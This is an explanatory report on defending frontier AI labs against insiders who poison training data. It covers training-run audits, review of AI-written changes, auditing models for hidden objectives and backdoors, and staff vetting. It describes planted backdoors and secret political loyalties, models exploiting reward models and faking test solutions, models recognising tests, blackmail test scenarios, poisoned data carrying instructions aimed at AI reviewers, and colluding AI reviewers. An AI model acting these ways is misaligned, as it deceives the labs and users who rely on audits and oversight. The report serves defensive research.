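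All these reviewers were looking at ordinary flaws. The best-known test with deliberately deceptive changes involved the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send its maintainers a handful of patches they called "hypocrite commits". Each one appeared to fix a small bug but was meant to introduce a vulnerability. Wu and Lu had not asked the maintainers for permission, and when the experiment became widely known in April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the university. The researchers then withdrew their paper.

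The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch sent under the false names. This is some evidence that review works, but a handful of patches is too few to estimate a success rate. The maintainers also re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university, most of them apparently made in good faith. They judged 349 correct, found 39 that still needed fixing, and found another 25 that later changes had already fixed. Expert reviewers had therefore accepted at least 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total, without being deceived.

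Training data is harder to review than code. A programmer can run a suspicious function and see what it does, but nobody can tell by reading 50,000 conversations exactly what a model will learn from them. A lab could train a small model on the new data alone and compare its behaviour before and after, which would probably reveal a crude slant but not a backdoor.

### Checking the run afterwards

A training-run audit is meant to catch an insider who skips the approval process and feeds extra data directly into a run. The obvious method is to repeat the training from the records and compare the weights. But this roughly doubles the computing required, and the weights can differ slightly even if nobody tampered with the run.

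In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run. An auditor picks some of them, repeats the training from each to the next, and measures how far the result is from the recorded checkpoint:

reproduction error = distance between the repeated and recorded weights ÷ average distance the weights moved in that stretch

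The auditor accepts the stretch of training if the error is below a set tolerance. Hardware differences make the tolerance necessary, but it also gives a forger room to cheat. Other researchers soon found ways to fake a training history. A forger could start from supposedly random weights that were already close to the final ones, or craft training examples that pushed the weights in a chosen direction.

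Proof of learning was designed to settle who owned a model, so it only had to defeat forgers who used less computing power than the original training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pursued the harder goal of showing which data had produced a model, even if the forger had as much computing power as the developer.

Their first tool ties the order of the training data to its content. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed s:

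s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is the hash function and d₁ to dₐ are the examples. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in one example would change both, so a forger cannot design data to suit a particular moment in training.

The second tool uses a quirk of how models learn. Just after training on an example, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measured it as follows:

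memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

If a checkpoint shows no jump in memorisation of the data that the record places just before it, the record is probably false. An auditor can test only 1% of the data in each stretch of training, so the new tests take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The tests worked on models with up to 1 billion parameters. They caught histories spliced together from two different runs and false claims to have used data that the developer had left out.

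Secretly added data is harder to catch, because an auditor cannot test for memorisation of examples they have never seen. It may show up as an unusually large change in the weights, which the auditor can investigate by repeating that stretch of training. The smallest addition in Choi and colleagues' main experiment was 5% of the data in one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one-sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

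They considered a dishonest company facing an outside inspector. A lab looking for a dishonest employee has an easier task, because it can log the run automatically, keep the logs away from the training team and give its auditors access to everything. It can also check a whole run by replaying it, if the replay is exact.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can replay a training run exactly on a different kind of chip. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips add in different orders, and over thousands of training steps these small differences lead to different models. In the paper's method, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation. When a value falls close to a rounding boundary,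 the trainer records whether it was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds it the same way. With this method, the trainer and auditor got identical weights on three types of chip.

Identical weights have identical hashes, which makes a dispute easy to settle. Each side combines its own checkpoint hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole run in a structure called a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, the two sides work back down the tree, halving the search each time. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need only ten comparisons to find the first one that differs, so an investigator would know which stretch of training to examine.

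The largest model in these tests was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, or about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, post-training on 100 million tokens would need about 4 terabytes, which is easily affordable, but a run on 100 trillion tokens would need about 4 million. A larger model would log more for every token. A lab that replayed a run on the same type of chip might not need the log, since Srivastava and colleagues got repeatable results that way without it. But they left distributed training, which all frontier models use, for future work.

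Reinforcement learning is another obstacle, because the model generates much of its own training data during training. Choi and colleagues cannot compute their seed from data that does not yet exist. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also notes this limit. A lab can save the model's answers and replay the updates based on them, but it must also reproduce the answers to prove that the model gave them. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote some of the underlying calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly.

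Cryptographers hope to avoid replays with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs are far too slow for full training. Srivastava and colleagues report that one system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a model with about 10 million parameters, and that their own method could run and audit the same step in six seconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this work as still in the early prototype stage.

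Newer systems are faster because they prove less. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to tie a model to an approved dataset without verifying each training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from researchers at Peking University, has the developer commit to a finished model before the auditor chooses test passages, then prove how well the model predicts them. Proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method stops a developer from substituting a better-behaved model for the test, but it does not reveal what the model was trained on.

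| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | Small additions of data |
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.3 to 1.7 times normal training time for the auditor | Training across many machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 10 million | 22 minutes per step | Too slow for large models |
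| Zero-knowledge test of the finished model (*zkLLMPoT*) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered | Does not identify the training data |

Even a perfect audit would prove only which data went into a model, not whether it was clean. If the second approver signed a poisoned dataset, all the hashes would match, and an exact replay would produce the same backdoor. If someone later discovered the poisoned data, investigators could use the records to find out who had submitted and approved it, and which other models had been trained on it.

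### What the controls cost

The most complete record of a run would include the weights after every step. One copy of Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so if training took a million steps, the copies would fill 10 million terabytes. A hash of each copy would need only 32 bytes, or 32 megabytes for the entire run. But nobody can recover a model from its hash, so a sensible lab would hash every step and keep a full copy of perhaps one step in a thousand, which would still take 10,000 terabytes.

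Delay may be a bigger problem than storage. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that a typical code review at Google took less than four hours. That is quick for ordinary software but too slow for a researcher who tries six versions of a dataset in a day. A lab could require approval only for data that goes into a model it plans to release. It would then have to treat text written by experimental models as untrusted, because an insider could poison an experimental model and use its output to poison the one meant for release.

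The strictest controls change how people work. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so an engineer could not try a quick fix on a failing run without getting it tested and signed. They would also require large transfers of weights between sites to travel on encrypted drives, which they say may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND found that experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or unworkable.

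A lab can avoid one of these drawbacks by requiring a second approver for releases but not for emergencies. If a model starts giving dangerous answers, waiting for approval could do harm. One person should be able to take the model offline or restore the last approved version, since neither action lets them introduce anything new.

Shared control also gives unusual power to whoever runs it. Someone who can add approvers, issue signing keys or grant exceptions may be able to evade every other safeguard, so changes to the approval system also need two people. A small group will still understand the system well enough to defeat it together, and executives may have the authority to overrule them.

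Forethought expects these costs to fall. It argues that by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, AI will be able to do much of the engineering needed to track all training data securely. It thinks companies will more likely than not be tracking it this way by then.

### When AI writes the changes and reviews them

Roughly 30,000 agents were at work at Anthropic in August 2026. If each agent proposed just three changes a day, and 1,000 engineers each carefully reviewed ten a day, people would review about one change in nine.

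An insider could also use an agent to get around the two-party rule, by telling it to write a poisoned dataset and then approving the dataset as the second party. The records would show an author and a separate reviewer, even though one person controlled both. GitHub, where many companies store their code, prevented this when it launched its coding agent in 2025. A developer who assigns a task to the agent cannot give the required approval for the result. Labs need the same rule for data and a record of who instructed each agent.

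A great advantage of AI reviewers is that they could examine all 50,000 conversations in the example dataset instead of a sample, without lapses caused by boredom. By May 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. One use was re-reviewing minor updates to changes that people had already approved. This saves a lot of time, but an insider could exploit it by getting a harmless change past a human and then adding the harmful part as a small update.

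A poisoned dataset might also contain instructions telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Thiergart and colleagues list inputs designed to compromise AI code review among the threats that labs should screen for. Delaney and colleagues point out that a rogue person or model could corrupt both the training data and the AI evaluators used in training.

The most serious problem is that copies of one model share its flaws. If a model has a 1% chance of having a backdoor, and copies of it write and review a change, there is a 1% chance that both the writer and the reviewer are compromised. With two models whose 1% risks are independent, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000. But the risks are independent only if the models have separate origins. An older model from the same lab may have been trained on the same poisoned data, and a newer one may have been trained on the older one's output. A model from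 another company would be a better check, but the lab would have to be willing to give a competitor's product access to its training data.

*AI Control* (2023), a paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested ways to use a reviewer that might be colluding with the author of the code. The researchers had GPT-4 write programs, some with deliberate backdoors, and had another copy of GPT-4 look for the backdoors. A weaker but more trusted model rewrote parts of the code before review to discourage the copies from cooperating through secret signals. The researchers also proposed inserting known backdoors to see whether the reviewer reported them. A lab could test reviewers of datasets in the same way, although a reviewer that passed every test might still ignore a particular trigger the testers hadn't thought of.

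Labs can also reduce the number of changes that people need to read. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, AI agents could write and run experiments without full human review, as long as they worked in confined machines outside the weight enclaves. People would focus their review on code and data that the lab wanted to move into the enclaves. That could cut thousands of daily changes to a manageable number, but the remaining changes would be the most important ones, and AI would have written most of those too. A reviewer who does not understand why an agent chose a particular set of examples will be tempted to ask another agent whether to approve them.

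## Auditing a trained model for hidden objectives

If a poisoned dataset gets past its approvers, the company's last chance to catch the damage before release is to audit the finished model. An audit can work even if nobody suspected the insider or noticed anything wrong with the data, but only if the hidden behaviour leaves a sign the auditor can recognise. To find out how often it does, researchers train hidden behaviours into models and test whether auditors who haven't been told what they are can find them.

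### What an auditor can examine

Auditors who see only a model's outputs ("black-box" access) send it prompts and read the replies. They can sometimes also write the first few words of a reply and let the model continue, which may lead it to produce text it otherwise would not. Auditors with access to the internals ("white-box" access) can study the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Auditors with access to the training data can search it for examples that would explain odd behaviour.

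A frontier lab's customers can usually see only a model's outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also study its internals, but developers seldom publish all the training data. Auditors inside a lab could have access to the outputs, internals and training data, though an insider might have falsified the data records.

### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training, and real ones have flaws that a model can learn to exploit. The researchers invented dozens of these flaws, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and taught the model about them with a large collection of documents. The model began putting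 chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. It also exploited invented flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, writing prompts that drew revealing responses from the model, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features that people can often name. Simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

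The game is encouraging for labs that audit their own models, but one team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of access, since the teams may have differed in skill. The documents also made the winners' task easier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that when interpretability tools helped an auditor win later rounds of the game, they did so by making it easier to trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. An insider who planted only 250 documents, or deleted them afterwards, would leave much less to find in that data.

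### Looking for a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's auditors had a harder objective to find and less access, since they saw only the models' outputs. The models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, had the narrow loyalty to a politician that activated only for users with extreme views.

The auditors used five techniques in the main tests. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, started a confession for it to finish, started a supposedly private note for it to finish, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They tried each technique 30 times on each model at several levels of prior knowledge. The counts below combine the three models.

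| What the auditors knew | Loyalty detected | Same tests on the three original models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | None |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | None |
| The same, and what activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 | None |
| The same, and who the politician is, but not what activates the loyalty | 21 of 450 (4.7%) | None |

The auditors did slightly better when they knew whom the loyalty served, but no better when they knew when it would appear. The best result was 5 detections in 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly about the named politician.

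These counts include only cases that Lamerton and Roger confirmed by hand. Across all their tests of this type, an AI judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 did. Models often respond to leading questions by claiming a secret objective they don't have. A lab that accepted such confessions could waste weeks investigating a clean model.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model. The loyal behaviour appeared only when Petri was given the politician's name. When Petri was given everything, including the activation condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. But comparing rates between models would have led an auditor to flag the wrong one at 1.5 billion parameters, because the original model, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for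 its loyal version.

Comparing different names within one model worked better. When auditors who knew the activation condition applied the five techniques to the 7-billion-parameter model, they found apparent loyalty to the real politician in 18% of attempts and to four others in 4% to 8%. This supports Banerjee's suggestion of testing a model for loyalty to each name on a list, but the auditor also has to guess the activation condition. With 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, 25 names would require 25,000 conversations, which a lab could automate. A list of 2,000 names would require 2 million. If one innocent name in 20 stood out by chance, the longer list would also produce about 100 false leads.

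### What small models and a narrow loyalty leave open

The auditors found little partly because the loyalty was fragile. A more reliable loyalty would serve the attacker better but would also give auditors more chances to detect it.

A broad loyalty would create still more chances to detect it, because it could affect conversations on many subjects, but each sign might be harder to recognise. Encouraging political violence is conspicuous, whereas giving a rival company slightly worse engineering advice could pass for an ordinary mistake. Auditors would have to think of comparing the answers given to the favoured company and its rivals, and they would need many answers to do so.

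Detection did not get clearly easier or harder as models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but frontier models differ in more than size. They are much better at recognising tests, so one with a hidden loyalty might behave well throughout an audit. They also write out long reasoning before they answer, which could expose a loyalty that a smaller model would act on without explanation. Lamerton and Roger did not examine their models' internals and suggest doing so as the next step.

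### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent to investigate 56 models. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret loyalty in the form of a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained every model not to confess.

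The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a second AI that wrote many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
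| Chat and the results of a standard Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other white-box tools sometimes helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the output-only tools did better, with 15 of 16.

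These results seem to conflict with the 2025 game, where the only team limited to the model's outputs lost. One likely explanation is that the winning teams had the training data and the agent did not. The agent also struggled to interpret its tools' results. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed clearly to programming-test formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. A more capable agent would probably get more out of the same tools.

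Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found it in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models, but in only 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations instead of documents describing it, and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An insider who knew this research would choose the training methods that made the behaviour hardest to find.

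Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model. The success rates overstate how useful the agent would be to a lab, because it was allowed ten guesses and the lab might have to check nine wrong ones before finding the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during ordinary training.

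### Detectors and probes

Contractors in the US intelligence programme TrojAI worked on a simpler task, deciding whether a model contained a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, the contractors settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and needs no test prompts, but it works best when the model is small and there are clean models to compare it with. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the backdoor. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

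The best detectors from four teams each scored 1.0 in the programme's April 2024 language-model round, on the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test set of just 12 models, six of them clean. A detector that guessed would rank all six poisoned models above all six clean ones about once in 924 tries, so four perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. But 12 models are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

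All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. This is a serious gap because an attacker who can use a trigger many times may be content with one that works only occasionally. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

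Reese and colleagues also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. To build one, they recorded activations when a backdoor was active and when it was not, then averaged each group. They scored a new input as follows:

score = a · (m₁ − m₀)

Here a is the activation for the new input, m₁ is the average activation when the backdoor was active, and m₀ is the average when it was not. A high score means the new activation resembles the active cases. The probes averaged 0.935 on the same accuracy index. They did best, at 0.998, when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, and averaged 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

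Building these probes required examples of each trigger, and an auditor who had such examples would already have found the backdoor. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes without any trigger examples. They used the activations produced by generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers yes and no. These probes scored above 0.99 on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The team cautioned that the backdoors might have been unusually easy to detect because of how they had been trained.

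Later evidence is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on using probes to detect sabotage and unspoken deception, cites several studies in which probes matched or beat monitors that read only outputs. It also cites a 2026 test in which probes did not work on a model with a hidden goal. Even an excellent probe would raise mostly false alarms in daily use if triggers were rare. If one conversation in a million contained a trigger and the probe wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would face about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

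None of TrojAI's test models had more than 7 billion parameters. The contractors' detectors also tended to fit the details of one round and had to be retuned for the next, but an auditor at a frontier lab would not know what kind of backdoor to tune for. Reese and colleagues conclude that the security of today's large language models is unsolved.

### Turning activations into text

In Anthropic's newer method, researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation in readable text and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The description scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Auditors don't have to decide in advance what to look for, which is a great advantage when the objective is unknown.

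Anthropic tested the method on the auditing game's chocolate-loving model, which had dozens of strange habits. With these descriptions, an automated auditor that could not see the training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

The descriptions can be wrong. One referred to a white jacket that was not in the text. Auditors can catch such an error by rereading the text, but they can't easily check statements about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long conversation. Both copies start from the model under audit, so if that model has a secret loyalty, the copy that writes the descriptions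 may have it too.

### Backdoors that no audit can find

Auditors may never find some backdoors, even with better tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check that treats a few digits of each application as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Only someone with the company's private key can produce valid signatures, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one that triggers the backdoor.

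This construction works for any model, but it is guaranteed to stay hidden only from auditors who see nothing but the model's outputs. Someone who inspected the model's structure might notice the signature check. A stronger guarantee has been proved for two simple kinds of neural network. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Even an auditor who has the weights, the data and those random numbers cannot tell the resulting model from an honest one.

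The proofs cover classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the stronger result has not been extended to large language models. They assume that the auditor has realistic limits on computing power, that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the attacker controls more than the data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an insider who can only add poisoned examples cannot get this kind of protection. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training to recognise it too. If the trigger is too complicated to learn that way, the attacker's training will also fail.

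Kaneko found no exception in tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the argument applies only if the defender has the weights and already has examples of the trigger. It therefore helps a lab block a backdoor after someone has discovered it in use, and does little for an auditor who doesn't know whether one exists.

Together, the two results are a good argument for strict control of training code, random numbers and weights, since an insider who can change only the data cannot plant the strongest kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever checks the training could supply the random numbers. Deriving the seed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues do, serves a similar purpose.

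### What labs check before release

Labs publish the results of their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tests its models in simulations where they could do harm, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut the model down or deleting important files during a coding task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe using the new text descriptions of model activations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic also used them on Claude Mythos Preview.

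These audits revealed a problem with the tests, which Claude sometimes seemed to recognize as tests. In the file-deletion test, the descriptions suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. A secretly loyal model that could tell tests from real use this well could behave perfectly until its release.

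A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes white-box methods more urgent. Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

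Nobody planted most of the misconduct in Anthropic's published examples, such as cheating on a training task. The same audits might catch an insider's work, but a blackmail test would reveal loyalty to a foreign government only if the scenario affected that government's interests. To search for planted loyalties, auditors would have to test scenarios that affect each likely beneficiary, and compare the results with those for similar countries, companies or people.

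### When vetting and access controls have failed

An audit is most useful against insiders whom other defences are least able to stop. An executive might control the vetting programme and waive the approval rule, but someone else could still examine the altered model. If the lab provided enough access, an outside auditor could do this without relying on the lab's account of its own staff.

A clean audit should reassure a lab only slightly. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a hidden loyalty. If the audit would find it 35% of the time, about as often as AuditBench's agent succeeded by chatting, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 150. If the audit would find it only 5% of the time, roughly as in Lamerton and Roger's tests with a known politician, the chance falls only to about 1 in 105.

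Using several methods should help, because they find different things. In AuditBench, the auditing agent found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 investigations by chatting with the model, and in 41 of 64 when it had Petri's results. For a hidden concern about animal welfare, chatting alone succeeded 60 times, compared with 37 with Petri's results. A lab should also keep the exact tests from the people who train the model. An insider who can run the audit privately can keep adjusting the model until it passes, and training AuditBench's models not to confess made them harder to catch.

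An audit can also help investigators find the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the text descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. That problem was apparently accidental, but a lab could trace deliberately planted data the same way, then check its approval records to see who had submitted it.

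Repairing the model is harder. TrojAI's contractors could weaken backdoors, but Reese and colleagues say that no current method guarantees complete removal. It is safer to return to a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered training and repeat everything after it. This might require fairly little retraining if the data was added near the end of post-training, but the lab could lose months of work if it was added early in pre-training.

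## Staff vetting at frontier AI companies in 2026

Because an audit can miss a loyalty planted in a model, AI companies also try to keep likely saboteurs away from their models. In 2026 the largest companies hired former intelligence officers, closed off parts of their offices and monitored their staff, mainly to stop spies from stealing secrets. They have published very little about whom they vet or how many people fail.

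### What the companies do

Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation. It has recruited people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure employees after they join.

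Background checks are well suited to catching false identities, because an investigator can compare an applicant's documents, degrees and former employers with independent records. They would not catch a genuine researcher whom a foreign intelligence service recruits two years into the job. A company depends on monitoring and on employees who report being approached to detect that kind of recruitment.

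OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make it harder to overhear a conversation or photograph a whiteboard, but they do little against someone who corrupts training data, because that person probably works inside the closed area.

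The companies are also competing for investigators. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that too few experienced people are available to fill them.

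Hiring figures show how much effort a company is making, but not whether its vetting works. Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators more useful information in confidence, including a summary of background checks for high-risk roles, any breaches of security rules, and the number of people flagged. They also ask for approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level of access, so that a regulator could see whether 50 people or 2,000 can change a model. They caution that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch.

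### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. Security footage showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. These details come from the criminal complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

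On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired him and said it had evidence that he planned to hide more recorders around the building. The company had used its own AI models to study the device and identify who planted it. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

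His purpose is much less clear. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes a court filing about his contacts with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to the filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He could have been gathering this information for a foreign government, or because he hoped to do business with one.

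In November lawyers for Alfozan, who has not been convicted, said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi officials. The hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

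News organisations also differ about what footage from 5 October shows. KQED says it shows Alfozan planting a recorder, while AsiaOne describes him looking behind a television where a recorder had been. OpenAI had already found the first device by that date.

The case is about alleged spying, and nobody has accused Alfozan of corrupting a model. Requiring a second approver for training data would not have prevented anyone from hiding a recorder. A camera in the room might have, but Tucker reported that there wasn't one when the device was hidden. A check in July 2025 might have revealed contacts in Saudi Arabia, but almost any honest Saudi engineer would have contacts there. Asking employees each year about outside job offers and contact with foreign officials would have been more relevant, if they answered truthfully. The company's records of what Alfozan asked its internal AI tool may be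 the most useful evidence for its other investigations, because an engineer rarely needs to know which executives will meet a foreign minister.

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Five people said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. One complaint was that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. In August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security systems.

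A shared repository used to be too dense for an intruder to search easily, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. This affects vetting because a company may have checked an employee only lightly, assuming they could see little of importance. If the repository contains the code for data filters, a would-be saboteur could also learn how to write poisoned examples that pass them.

### The Commerce letter and the offer of help

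The US government has pressured AI companies over their foreign staff and offered to help vet those employees. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and green-card holders are exempt. Defence contractors and chip makers have followed this "deemed export" rule for decades.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also had to block its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models, so it could impose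 similar restrictions on another model or company.

Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. The industry objected, and that June's executive order on AI did not include the idea.

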